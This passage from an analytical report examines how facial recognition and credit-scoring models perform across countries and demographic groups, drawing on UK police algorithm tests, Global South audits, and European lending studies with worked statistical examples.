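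The forces' claim that the higher threshold cost them useful leads can't be checked from the published figures, which don't include how many leads turned out to be correct. On the volunteers' photos, going from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7 percentage points of true matches. If the loss in real searches was similar, and most of the old leads had been correct, the share of searches with a potential match should have dipped slightly, but it fell by three quarters. Either many of the old leads were false, or real crime-scene images are so much worse than the volunteers' photos that genuine matches also score low. Probably both are true, but the figures don't show in what proportion.

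The Home Office relies on people to catch the errors. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and neither is supposed to treat a match as evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches by November 2025, but that count excludes people whom officers questioned and let go.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how well these checks work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's account, reports that some investigators did not know they needed to make further enquiries before acting on the results, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology*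 (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the brief change of threshold.

### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office has bought another imported algorithm, from the French company Idemia, to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and custody photos. The lowest score for a genuine match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors of either kind for any group.

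The laboratory had to choose thresholds outside that range to see any differences. The two algorithms spread their errors differently even when their overall rates are roughly similar.

| Algorithm and threshold | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |
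| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Idemia's rate for Black subjects is about 1.5 times its rate for white subjects, and the laboratory found no significant ethnic difference in the false positive identification rate even at an overall rate of 5%. If the threshold is too high, the algorithm misses some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 7,727, it found 95% of Black men but 90% of Black women.

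The perfect result deserves some caution. The laboratory found the error-free range on the same photos it used to measure errors, and a new set of faces might put a few scores inside that range. Zero false matches in 3,914 searches is also consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.1%, or higher, because the searches come from only 401 people. At 25,000 searches a month, a rate of 0.1% would produce 25 false matches. The police database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so the best-scoring stranger in it will usually score higher than the one in the test. These doubts don't make Cognitec's software the better choice, but the laboratory's example of a good threshold, 3,500, needs another test on the full database.

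The Home Office planned operational tests of the new algorithm for early 2026. The inspectorate's search figures run to March 2026, so most of those searches probably used Cognitec's software.

Old software probably explains some of the British problem. The PND ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and a Cognitec manager told the outlet that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. The laboratory's report covers only 5.5, so that claim rests on the supplier's word, but it is plausible because NIST saw some developers improve a lot after 2019. An importer that never updates its software keeps whatever gaps the software had when it was bought.

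### Whom police search for, and who is in the database

When police search old footage, a false match usually puts a stranger in the photo database at risk, whereas with live cameras the person at risk is the one walking past. London police cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, and he spent 30 minutes proving his identity to officers.

Because false matches tend to come from the same group as the person searched for, the mix of searches affects who appears on candidate lists. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect for Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. It concluded that the mix of searches can matter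 more than the algorithm's bias.

That is right about the totals, but the algorithm still puts Asian men and Black women at far greater risk than white men, relative to how often police arrest each group. White men were 69% of those arrests and 29% of the false candidates. Asian men were 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false candidates, and Black women were 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false candidates.

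The composition of the database also matters, and the test database was balanced by design, unlike a real one. NIST's sum over groups allows a rough guess at the live system, assuming that the 19 million photos divide by ethnicity as arrests do (82% white, 10% Black, 8% Asian), that people falsely match only within their own group, and that the software makes every comparison separately. The FPIRs at 0.80 then imply that a comparison between two Black people has about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of a false match, and one between two white people about 1 in 150 million. A search for someone not in the database would return a false match for about 10% of white subjects, 64% of Asian subjects and 82% of Black subjects.

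I wouldn't put weight on the exact numbers, especially the white figure, which depends on about one search, but the direction of the change is informative. The gap between Black and white subjects shrinks from about 140-fold to 8-fold, partly because the database holds fewer Black people and partly because no rate can go above 100%, while false matches become common. An FPIR measured on 180,000 photos is a poor guide to the FPIR on a database of 19 million, even at the same threshold and with the same people.

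### Cameras, lighting and image quality

The volunteers' photos were good. Their eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and the photographer took another picture if the first was blurred. Real searches often start from much worse material, and the inspectors found officers uploading blurred images and images with several faces in them. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes the same problem in the database itself: a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face recognition. Scottish forces search the same national database as the rest of the UK, so the low match rate can't be blamed on a foreign algorithm meeting unfamiliar faces. (The 2% and the 56% may count different things, such as confirmed and potential matches.)

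Bad images mostly cause missed matches, and in some systems those are the harmful errors. Ride-hailing companies ask drivers for a selfie to check that the account holder is driving. For *Uber's facial recognition is locking Indian drivers out of their accounts*, an article in MIT Technology Review, Bansal (2022) surveyed about 150 drivers in India. Nearly half had lost access to their accounts, temporarily or permanently, after problems with the selfie. Many blamed a haircut, a shaved head or a new beard, and others blamed poor light. These are the drivers' own explanations, and an error rate can't be calculated from a survey of this kind. If the drivers are right, more Indian faces in the training data would fix only part of the problem, because the cause lies in the conditions of use.

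### Audits on Indian and other Global South faces

*Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (Jain and Parsheera, 2021) tested four commercial tools, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, on photos of Indian election candidates, whose sex and age are on the public record. All four misclassified women's gender more often than men's, and the worst was wrong for 14.68% of women. Their age estimates were off by more than ten years for 14.3% to 42.2% of candidates, depending on the tool.

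This audit tested gender classification, age estimation and face detection, but not matching. A gender classifier assigns one photo to a category, whereas a matcher compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person, so a 14.68% error in gender classification gives no estimate of a matcher's FMR. A tool could be poor at telling Indian women from Indian men and still be good at telling one Indian woman from another. The audit does show that suppliers were selling face software for use on Indians with error rates that two researchers could find using about 32,000 public photos.

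*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately five commercial and open-source systems predict gender from photos of 6,579 athletes from eight countries. More than half of the athletes were from the Global South. Accuracy ranged from 38.1% to 98.2%, and the gap in accuracy between men and women from the Global South reached 38.5 percentage points. The benchmark includes deliberately altered copies of each photo, so the lowest figures may not apply to ordinary photos.

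Jaiswal and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by retraining an open-source model on a small number of labeled examples ("few-shot" training) and by a contrastive method, which teaches a network to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart. In one setting the gap between men and women fell from 50 points to 1.5. That is a large improvement for so little data, but gender has only two labels in this benchmark, and a few examples can be enough to move the boundary between them. A face matcher has to distinguish thousands of people it has never seen, so a handful of photos would probably not reduce false matches as much, though the experiment didn't test this.

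### Exporters who collect local faces

Some exporters have sought photos of people missing from their training data. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for a face recognition system. Press reports at the time said the deal included access to Zimbabweans' photos, which would help the company improve its software on darker skin. Critics objected that Zimbabweans had not consented.

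It is unknown whether CloudWalk's deal with Zimbabwe improved its software. It is unclear from public records how many photos the company received, if any, and there seems to be no published test of the software on African faces before and after the deal. Such a test could easily be done by keeping the old version, training a new one on the photos, and running both at the same threshold on people who appear in neither training set. A network that has learned to tell many Zimbabweans apart should give lower similarity scores to pairs of Zimbabwean strangers, which would mean fewer false matches. CloudWalk could also sell the improved software anywhere with a similar population, so the deal may have been worth more to CloudWalk than to Zimbabwe.

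### A shift, or a bias the system would show anywhere?

Software from the German company Cognitec did very well on white British subjects and badly on Black and Asian ones. Most of the failure would probably have appeared in Germany too if anyone had run the same test there on Black and South Asian residents. The photos were clean, and NIST had found the same kind of pattern in many algorithms.

The two descriptions are compatible. Weighting the FPIRs at 0.80 by the census shares of the three groups in England and Wales gives an average of about 0.7%. In a country where everyone had the same FPIR as the Black volunteers, the average would be 5.5%, about eight times as high, although no group's own rate had changed. Errors that have little effect on the supplier's average at home would then be typical for users abroad. In the terms of the loan example, this is covariate shift, because there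 are more of the cases that were already hard.

A test before export could have found the problem with Cognitec's software, since 111 Black and 98 Asian volunteers were enough to reveal it and a supplier can recruit that many people in most large European cities. Idemia's algorithm was also imported into Britain but had far smaller gaps, which suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered more than whether it was imported. Other failures depend on local conditions that no test in the supplier's country could reproduce, such as unusable custody photos or a database a hundred times larger than the one in the test.

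The hardest case is a minority with few members in the supplier's country. Western Australia's police have been trialing live face recognition from the Japanese company NEC, and Burt (2026), in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*, reports complaints from the privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates that the consultation was rushed. The police count nine incorrect alerts in 1.38 million scans over five months, according to Bot Mutiny, and a civil liberties group disputes how they calculated the error rate. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show whether the system works for Aboriginal people. Suppose they were 4% of the passers-by and ten times as likely as everyone else to set off a false alert. They would account for two or three of the nine, and the overall error rate would still look low. To find out, the police would need to test the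 software on enough Aboriginal volunteers to measure an error rate for them.

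## Credit scoring: one model for several countries

A single credit model can rank borrowers in several similar countries almost as well as separate national models can. That result comes from a comparison of three neighboring countries, where the shared model was trained on borrowers from all three. Few published credit studies test an exported model, which is not trained on borrowers from the country where it is used. On an Estonian platform that offered loans in four countries, accuracy was respectable for the whole portfolio, but ranking within each country was weak.

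### Ranking borrowers and predicting how many default

A scorecard is a formula that turns the details of a loan application into a measure of risk. To build one, a lender takes past borrowers, labels each one good or bad according to how far they fell behind on payments, and fits a model to those labels. The usual choice is logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each detail, such as age, occupation or time at the current address:

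$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. Lenders call the threshold for refusing a loan a cut-off.

The weights $\beta$ determine the order of the applicants, and the constant $\alpha$ moves them all up or down together. Raising $\alpha$ raises every predicted probability but does not change the order, so AUROC and Gini stay the same. A lender that only wants to turn away the riskiest 30% of applicants needs only the order to be right. If it also sets interest rates or reserves money for losses, it needs accurate probabilities too. Conversely, a model that gives everyone a 6% risk in a country where 6% default predicts the right number of defaults but has a Gini of zero.

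### One store card in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany

Andreeva, Ansell and Crook, in *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration* (published in 2008), tested whether one scorecard could serve Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. An international credit scoring consultancy gave them data on a single retail card offered in all three countries. The customers had applied between November 1998 and December 1999, and the researchers followed their accounts until November 2000. They classed an account as bad if it was ever at least two months in arrears, because the more traditional three months would have left too few bad accounts to work with.

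The lender had recorded 38 characteristics in Belgium, 60 in the Netherlands and 75 in Germany, but only 16 in all three. The researchers converted each answer into its weight of evidence, which is the natural logarithm of the share of good accounts with that answer divided by the share of bad accounts with it. If 20% of good customers and 40% of bad ones are single, the weight for being single is ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69.

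The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each country on the 16 shared variables, and a "generic" one on all three countries together. They also fitted a model for each country on everything the lender had recorded there. They trained each model on 70% of the accounts and tested it on the other 30%.

| | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted accounts | 26,290 | 82,237 | 75,848 |
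| Share that went bad | 11.8% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| AUROC, shared model | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| AUROC, national model, same 16 variables | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| AUROC, national model, all local data | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Sharing a model lowered AUROC by between 0.003 and 0.008. Dropping the local variables reduced it more, and in Germany the loss was 0.050, about six times the loss from sharing. The German model with all the local data used 23 extra variables, eight of them from credit bureaus. For a lender entering Germany, finding out what German lenders know about their applicants would have helped far more than re-estimating the weights on the variables it already had.

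The share of bad accounts was very similar in the three countries, which made the comparison easier because the shared model had almost no difference in default rates to account for. The researchers tested only how well the model ranked applicants and decided whom to accept, so it is unclear how well its probabilities matched the default rate in each country. It is also unknown how the rejected applicants, 37% to 45% of the total, would have repaid.

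Even so, a single cut-off gave different results in the three countries. With the cut-off set to refuse 10% of good customers overall, the shared model refused 6.9% of good customers in Belgium, 8.3% in Germany and 12.6% in the Netherlands. It also caught more of the bad accounts in the Netherlands (46%) than in Germany (28%) or Belgium (21%). Face matchers that use one threshold for everyone also have error rates that differ between groups.

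Andreeva and colleagues concluded that the shared model was better at this cut-off, since it caught 2,494 bad accounts and the national models caught 2,383. That lead depends on Belgian figures that can't all be right. The Belgian model refused 667 good customers and 256 bad ones at one cut-off, but 694 good customers and only 118 bad ones at another. Changing a cut-off moves both counts in the same direction, so one of these results must be a mistake. When the researchers held the number of refused good customers equal in each country, the national models caught 49 more bad accounts than the shared model in the Netherlands and Germany combined, out of nearly 6,000, so the fair reading is a tie.

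The shared and national models had nearly the same AUROC but accepted some different applicants. When the cut-off was set to refuse as many people as had actually gone bad, the two models gave different decisions for 7.7% of Belgian customers, 5.5% of Dutch ones and 5.6% of German ones. In Belgium, the national model scored self-employed people and those living with their parents more favorably, while the shared model did so for industrial workers, divorced people and those renting a flat.

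### Why imprecise weights cost so little

The three national models were different. Occupation was the most important variable in Belgium, and type of business was the most important in the other two countries. Marital status ranked fourth in the Netherlands and was not in the Belgian model. Andreeva and colleagues explain the shared model's success partly by the flat maximum effect, in which a linear model's accuracy changes little over a wide range of weights around the best ones.

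The mathematics is simplest for ordinary linear regression, and logistic regression behaves similarly. Let $y$ be the outcome, $s^*$ the best possible linear score, and $s$ any other linear score built from the same inputs. Whatever $s^*$ fails to explain about $y$ is uncorrelated with every input, and therefore with $s$ as well. It follows that

$$\text{corr}(s, y) = \text{corr}(s, s^*) \times \text{corr}(s^*, y)$$

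A credit score loses predictive power only to the extent that it disagrees with the best possible score, and two scores with quite different weights can agree closely. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs matter equally, so the right weights are 1 and 1, but a lender uses 2 and 1. The correlation between the two scores is 0.95, so the lender's score keeps 95% of the best score's correlation with the outcome. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, as age and years at an address might, it keeps 98%.

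The effect gives much less protection when a weight has the wrong sign. With weights of 2 and −1 on the uncorrelated inputs, the lender keeps only 32%. A reversed sign matters less in a long scorecard. With 16 equally important and uncorrelated inputs, one reversed sign still leaves 87.5%. The formula compares only scores built from the same inputs, so it does not measure the loss from missing ones. This fits the German result, where missing variables reduced performance a lot and shared weights reduced it only a little.

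Applicants' characteristics mostly predicted risk in the same direction in all three countries. Married and widowed applicants were the safest everywhere, and single applicants were the riskiest. Homeowners were less risky than renters, and older applicants were less risky than younger ones.

These results don't show how the model would do in a fourth country. The researchers trained the shared model on 70% of the accounts from each country, so its weights were already a compromise among Belgian, Dutch and German borrowers. Belgium is the nearest thing to a foreign country in the data, because it supplied only one account in seven, and the shared model lost just 0.006 there. That is mildly encouraging, but the model was still trained on about 18,000 Belgian accounts.

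These data would have allowed an export test, in which a model is trained on two countries and scores the third. Andreeva and colleagues warn that the countries are geographically and economically alike, and that the results might differ for countries such as Ireland and Italy. They cite an earlier attempt at a European scorecard, which found the shared model less predictive than national ones.

### When the same detail means the opposite

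Coefficients do sometimes change sign between countries. Kartsidze's (2019) master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Modeling short-term consumer loan defaults on example of European countries*, used data from an international company that makes small loans, typically for a month or two. For each of nine countries, Kartsidze fitted a logistic regression to 3,400 customers who had defaulted and 3,400 who had not, then tested it on 3,000 others.

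Larger loans and longer terms went with more defaults in all nine countries, and a longer record of repaid loans went with fewer. Two other features showed concept shift, meaning that their relationship to default differed between countries. Customers who agreed to receive marketing messages were less likely to default in Poland, the Czech Republic, Spain and Bulgaria, but more likely to default in Finland, Latvia, Sweden and Denmark. A longer gap since the last loan went with fewer defaults in most countries but more in Latvia.

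The national models had AUROCs from 0.717 in Bulgaria to 0.854 in Poland, with an average of 0.770. A single model for all nine countries reached 0.720, or 0.736 when the customer's country was included as an input. This drop is not directly comparable with the much smaller one in the three-country study, because the nine-country AUROC also compares defaulters in one country with payers in another.

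That comparison is hard for a shared model, because the same repayment record can be bad in one country and ordinary in another. The average customer's longest delay on an earlier loan was 18 days in Bulgaria and 197 days in Latvia, so a 60-day delay would stand out in Bulgaria and be well below average in Latvia.

Each of Kartsidze's national samples was designed to be half defaults, so the figures don't show how default rates differ between countries. An advantage of this design is that the combined model could not reach a high AUROC just by learning which countries have more defaults, as a model could with a real portfolio.

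### An Estonian platform in Finland, Spain and Slovakia

Bondora is an Estonian peer-to-peer lending platform where private investors fund personal loans. It rates each borrower from AA (safest) to HR (riskiest). Dömötör, Illés and Ölvedi (2023), in *Peer-to-peer lending*, analyzed Bondora's loans to people in Estonia, Finland, Spain and Slovakia. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower was more than 90 days late within a year of receiving the money. The first period in the table runs from December 2012 to October 2019, and the second from then until March 2021.

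| | Estonia | Finland | Spain | Slovakia | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, first period | 62,392 | 26,317 | 18,585 | 288 | 107,588 |
| Default rate | 18.1% | 43.7% | 58.2% | 70.5% | 31% |
| Platform's Gini | 28.8% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.9% | 41.1% |
| Loans, second period | 33,407 | 9,661 | 7,183 | 0 | 50,251 |
| Default rate | 12.5% | 22.5% | 51.3% | – | 20% |
| Platform's Gini | 25.1% | 16.9% | 14.7% | – | 37.9% |

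The platform's Gini for all loans is higher than its Gini in any single country. The Slovak figure is the closest, but it comes from only 288 loans. A worse rating consistently went with a higher default rate only in Estonia, and foreign borrowers generally defaulted more than Estonians with the same rating.

### How a pooled Gini hides weak ranking

AUROC depends on pairs of one defaulter and one payer, and when a portfolio covers several countries, the two often come from different ones. The pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

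$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,A_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the share of all defaulter–payer pairs in which the defaulter lives in country $i$ and the payer in country $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the probability that the model ranks such a pair correctly. The terms with $i = j$ measure ranking within a country, which is what matters to a lender choosing among Spanish applicants. The terms with $i \neq j$ mostly measure how well the model separates riskier countries from safer ones.

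Based on loan counts in the first period, only about 33% of the defaulter-payer pairs come from a single country. In another 53%, the defaulter comes from the country with the higher default rate, and in the remaining 14% the payer does. A model that uses only the borrower's country ranks the 53% correctly and the 14% wrongly, and it ties on the 33%, which count half. Its AUROC is 0.53 + 0.33/2, or about 0.69, and its Gini is about 39%.

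Dömötör and colleagues report 38.7% for the country variable alone, compared with 41.1% for the platform's full rating system, which used all the information the platform had about each person. In the second period, the same calculation gives 36% for country alone and 37.9% for the platform's system.

A bank that read only the pooled figure and bought this system for use in Spain would have got a Gini of 15% to 20%. The three-country card study did not have this problem because the countries' default rates were nearly equal. Its shared model's pooled AUROC of 0.745 lies between its results for the individual countries.

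### What went wrong abroad

Bondora's record is poor evidence of how a model trained in one country performs in another, because the platform does not publish its rating method. Its loan data include separate credit-agency scores for Spain, Finland and Estonia, which suggests that the ratings used some local information. By 2019 the platform also had years of Finnish and Spanish loans to learn from. The study covers one lender with one rating system in four countries, and the model's foreign origin may have had little to do with the results.

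On loans that had ended or on which borrowers had effectively stopped paying, investors' average annual return was 2.9% in Estonia, −7.6% in Finland, −15% in Slovakia and −22.6% in Spain. Dömötör and colleagues suspect that borrowers abroad may be less willing to repay an Estonian platform because it has trouble collecting debts across borders. They add that very high interest rates may have attracted the worst borrowers.

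Weak collection is a good explanation for high default rates but a less convincing one for poor ranking of borrowers. If it made careful and careless borrowers in Spain alike more likely to default, their order by risk would stay the same. It also doesn't fully explain the default rates, because the Finnish rate halved between the two periods, and differences between countries can't explain a change within one country. Changes in who borrowed, or in whom the platform accepted, probably mattered too.

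The ranking may have been weak because these borrowers were hard to tell apart with the available data. Dömötör and colleagues fitted a separate model to each country's borrowers, using income, existing debts, home ownership and the number of earlier loans, but the models' Ginis were only 12% to 23%. Even in Estonia the figure was 15% in the first period, about half the platform's Gini there. Local data of this kind would not have fixed the ratings, though the researchers think better information about the borrowers might have.

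### Correcting the odds

A wrong default rate is much easier to repair than a wrong order. In the label-shift case of the loan example, the overall default rate doubles from 6% to 12%, and the model's 10% and 2% for the two income bands should be 19.2% and 4.2%. Bayes' rule gives the correction. For any applicant with inputs $x$,

$$\frac{p(\text{default} \mid x)}{p(\text{pay} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{default})}{p(x \mid \text{pay})} \times \frac{p(\text{default})}{p(\text{pay})}$$

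Under label shift, defaulters have the same distribution of characteristics abroad as at home, and so do payers, so the first fraction on the right does not change. Only the overall odds of default change, from 0.06/0.94 = 0.0638 at home to 0.12/0.88 = 0.1364 abroad. The lender therefore multiplies each applicant's odds of default by 0.1364/0.0638, or 2.14.

The odds for the low band rise from 0.111 to 0.237, a probability of 19.2%. The odds for the high band rise from 0.0204 to 0.0436, a probability of 4.2%. In a scorecard, this amounts to adding ln 2.14 = 0.76 to the constant $\alpha$ and leaving the weights unchanged.

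The same procedure can do harm if the change is of another kind. The table shows the results of applying it to all three cases, with the multiplier calculated from the true default rate abroad.

| | (a) Covariate shift | (b) Label shift | (c) Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for the odds | 1.44 | 2.14 | 1.94 |
| Low band: corrected prediction (true rate) | 13.8% (10%) | 19.2% (19.2%) | 17.7% (20%) |
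| High band: corrected prediction (true rate) | 2.8% (2%) | 4.2% (4.2%) | 3.8% (2%) |
| Overall: corrected prediction (true rate) | 11.6% (8.4%) | 12% (12%) | 10.8% (11%) |

In (a), the original predictions were already correct for each band, so the correction counts the extra low-band applicants twice and predicts a default rate of 11.6% when the actual rate will be 8.4%.

In (c), the model now overestimates the risk of the safest customers, putting it at almost double the real figure, and still underestimates the risk of the riskiest. The lender would probably think the repair had worked, since the predicted total of 10.8% is close to the true 11%. If it priced its loans on these figures, it would drive away good borrowers with high rates and undercharge bad ones.

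A multiplier cannot change how the model ranks borrowers. If the default rates of the two bands were reversed abroad, so that 2% of the low band and 10% of the high band defaulted, the overall rate would still be 6%. The multiplier would then be 1, and the correction would leave the model's ranking completely backward. Bondora's Spanish loans have a milder version of this problem. A multiplier of 6.3 would raise the Estonian default rate of 18.1% to the Spanish rate of 58.2%, but Spanish borrowers with worse ratings would still not reliably be more likely to default.

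The correction also depends on the local default rate, which a new entrant doesn't know. Under a definition like the one Dömötör and colleagues used, a lender has to wait a year after making a loan to know whether the borrower defaulted, and it will make few loans at first. If 48 of the first 400 borrowers default, the estimated rate is 12%, but the 95% range runs from about 9% to 15%, and the multiplier could be anything from 1.5 to 2.8.

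### A separate constant for each country

A lender that already has data from several countries can make this correction within the regression by adding a country term, a constant that applies to everyone from that country. Within each country, the term works like the odds multiplier. Borup, Kurek and Rommer (2005) show how much it can matter in *Assessing the consequences of Basel II*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank. They predicted bankruptcy among small and medium-sized firms in France, Italy and Spain using a separate model for each country, a pooled model with country terms, and a pooled model without them.

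They then used each model's predicted probabilities of default to calculate how much capital a bank lending to these firms would have to hold against losses. The table gives the results as a percentage of the figure from the national model.

| | Italy | Spain | France | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-years that ended in bankruptcy | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.57% | 0.32% |
| Capital, national model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
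| Capital, pooled model with country terms | 105 | 90 | 104 | 99 |
| Capital, pooled model without country terms | 147 | 121 | 82 | 117 |

French firms went bankrupt more than three times as often as firms in the other countries. Without country terms, the pooled model could not adjust for this difference directly, so it underestimated risk for French firms and overestimated it for Italian and Spanish ones. These errors remained even though the model included firm size, age, industry and legal form, the definition of bankruptcy was the same in every country, and the database had harmonized the accounts. Adding country terms removed most of the error.

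The remaining 10% gap for Spain may mean that the predictors of bankruptcy carry different weights there, the kind of explanation Borup and colleagues favor. It could also be noise, because the Spanish data contain only 115 bankruptcies. The study treats the national models as one of three options. It doesn't establish which capital figure was right or compare how well the models ranked firms.

Borup and colleagues worried that banks would choose whichever method let them hold the least capital. Their figures also illustrate a problem with using a model in a new country. A regression can estimate a country term only for countries in its data, so the model has no term for the new one.

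### Few tests of a truly exported credit model

Few published credit studies train a model in one country and test it, unchanged, in another. *V4FinBench* (2026) comes fairly close, though it concerns companies rather than consumers. It adapts TabPFN, a model pretrained for prediction from tables of data, to 1.1 million yearly records of firms in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The adapted model predicted bankruptcy a year ahead among US-listed companies better than the original did, with an AUROC of 0.842 compared with 0.818 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.409 compared with 0.372.

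So training on Central European firms carried over to American ones to some extent. The gain is modest, and the test was easier than a real deployment abroad, because the researchers reset the decision threshold on American data. TabPFN also predicts from labeled examples supplied with each new case, and those examples must have been American, because the American dataset describes firms with different variables.

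The comparison was with an unadapted TabPFN, so it does not show how either version would have done against a model built in the United States. The two datasets also had different targets. The European data classed a firm as distressed if it had negative equity, negative earnings and too little cash or other short-term assets to cover its short-term debts, whereas the American label records bankruptcy filings.

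Pretrained models like TabPFN may become a common way for credit methods to cross borders, because many lenders can start from the same one. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, cautions that using the same model does not make lenders' risk estimates comparable when their data, definitions and calibration differ. It also notes that any weakness in a widely shared model would affect many lenders at once.

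Lenders that operate in several countries may reuse a method and retrain the model in each one. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit model at the digital bank Nubank that learns from customers' raw transactions, including the text descriptions. In one market, where it serves over 100 million users, it improved AUROC by 1.25% in relative terms. The researchers report that the same architecture (the design of the network) also brought gains in countries with other languages. Gains after retraining don't show that the trained model would work abroad, and a model that reads transaction descriptions in one language would presumably struggle with another.

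Some scores might work better across countries because they rely less on local records. *Psychometric Credit Scoring in Latin America* (Fine, 2025) studied a score based on borrowers' personality traits among 26,638 people in five countries. AUROCs ranged from 0.629 to 0.767, and default rates fell steadily from the worst score band to the best, a pattern Bondora's ratings showed only in Estonia. These figures show that one kind of score can rank borrowers in five countries, but not how much a locally built scorecard would have added. The AUROCs also varied too much for a lender to have predicted the result in one country from the result in another.

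Health research offers a better design. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, the study of childhood anemia, also trained models on one country at a time and tested them on each of 15 others, which gives 240 ordered pairs of countries. The choice of countries affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm. Good results from country A to country B did not imply good results from B to A. If credit behaves the same way, a Dutch scorecard's success in Belgium is little evidence that a Belgian scorecard would work in the Netherlands.

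## Institutional shift: different records, laws and definitions

Countries differ in the records they keep about borrowers, as well as in the borrowers themselves. A credit model takes its inputs from registers, payslips and application forms, and it predicts default as the lender or the law defines it. Institutional shift can therefore make the model's predictions wrong for people who behave exactly like the lender's customers in its home country.

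### What lenders can look up in four countries

Finland opened its Positive credit register on 1 April 2024. Until then, the credit records Finnish lenders shared about consumers were mostly lists of payment defaults. An extract from the register shows an applicant's current loan contracts and income, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *How does the register work*. Mondaq's *Positive credit register was introduced on 1 April 2024* explains that the register leaves out payment defaults and debt enforcement, which is why it is called "positive". It includes installments more than 60 days late, but the lender deletes that information once the borrower pays or agrees to a new payment plan. Lenders must check the register before granting consumer credit.

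The extract doesn't show lenders which other lenders an applicant owes or the interest rates on those loans, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Your data in the register*. It also leaves out loans that carry no interest or charges, because these never enter the register, according to the agency's *Changes to consumer credit regulations*.

Estonia is a few years behind. Its Credit Information Sharing Act came into force on 30 June 2026, but the register will not start until 2029, according to the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *New Credit Information Sharing Act will soon enter into force*. The register will cover home loans, consumer loans, car leases, hire purchase and quick loans.

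Peru has private credit bureaus that together cover every adult, as Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi explain in *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information*. But for someone who has never had a loan from a formal lender, the bureau score depends mainly on demographic details. The banking supervisor also runs a public registry that lists each borrower's total debt, longest payment delay at any lender and risk class (one of five) every month.

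| | What lenders can look up | What a model would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Current loans and income; delays over 60 days until the borrower catches up | Past delays since repaid, interest rates, interest-free loans |
| Estonia | No register of all debts until 2029 | A full list of debts to other lenders |
| Peru | Monthly debt, longest delay and risk class | Repayment history for people with no formal loans |
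| China, January 2018 | Central bank credit files on under 30% of the population | Files on everyone else |

Suppose a woman with three loans fell 70 days behind on one last year and then paid in full. The Peruvian registry would have put her in the "doubtful" class, which covers delays of 61 to 120 days. The Finnish register would list her three loans and no delay. A Peruvian model given the Finnish data would score her as someone who had always paid on time, unless the lender also found a default entry in a separate register.

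National ratings of credit records don't help much when deploying a credit model abroad. Snyder (2024), in *Essays on Credit Scoring and Credit Risk Data*, compared banks' opinions of their country's credit reporting with a World Bank index of its quality and found them only somewhat correlated. Snyder thinks the index should account for how many adults the records cover and treat private bureaus and public registries separately.

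### What a clean file means

An invented example shows how a difference in records affects a model. In a lender's home country, the register keeps every late payment. Of the lender's applicants there, 80% have always paid on time, and 4% of them will default. The other 20% have paid late before, and 20% of them will default. The overall default rate is 7.2%.

The lender now enters two countries whose people are identical to those at home. In the first, the register deletes a late payment once the borrower catches up. Suppose half of the late payers have caught up, and they are as risky as those who haven't. In the second country, nobody records late payments.

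| | Keeps late payments (home) | Deletes them once repaid | Never records them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a clean file | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| True default rate, clean file | 4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Model's prediction, clean file | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Overall default rate | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

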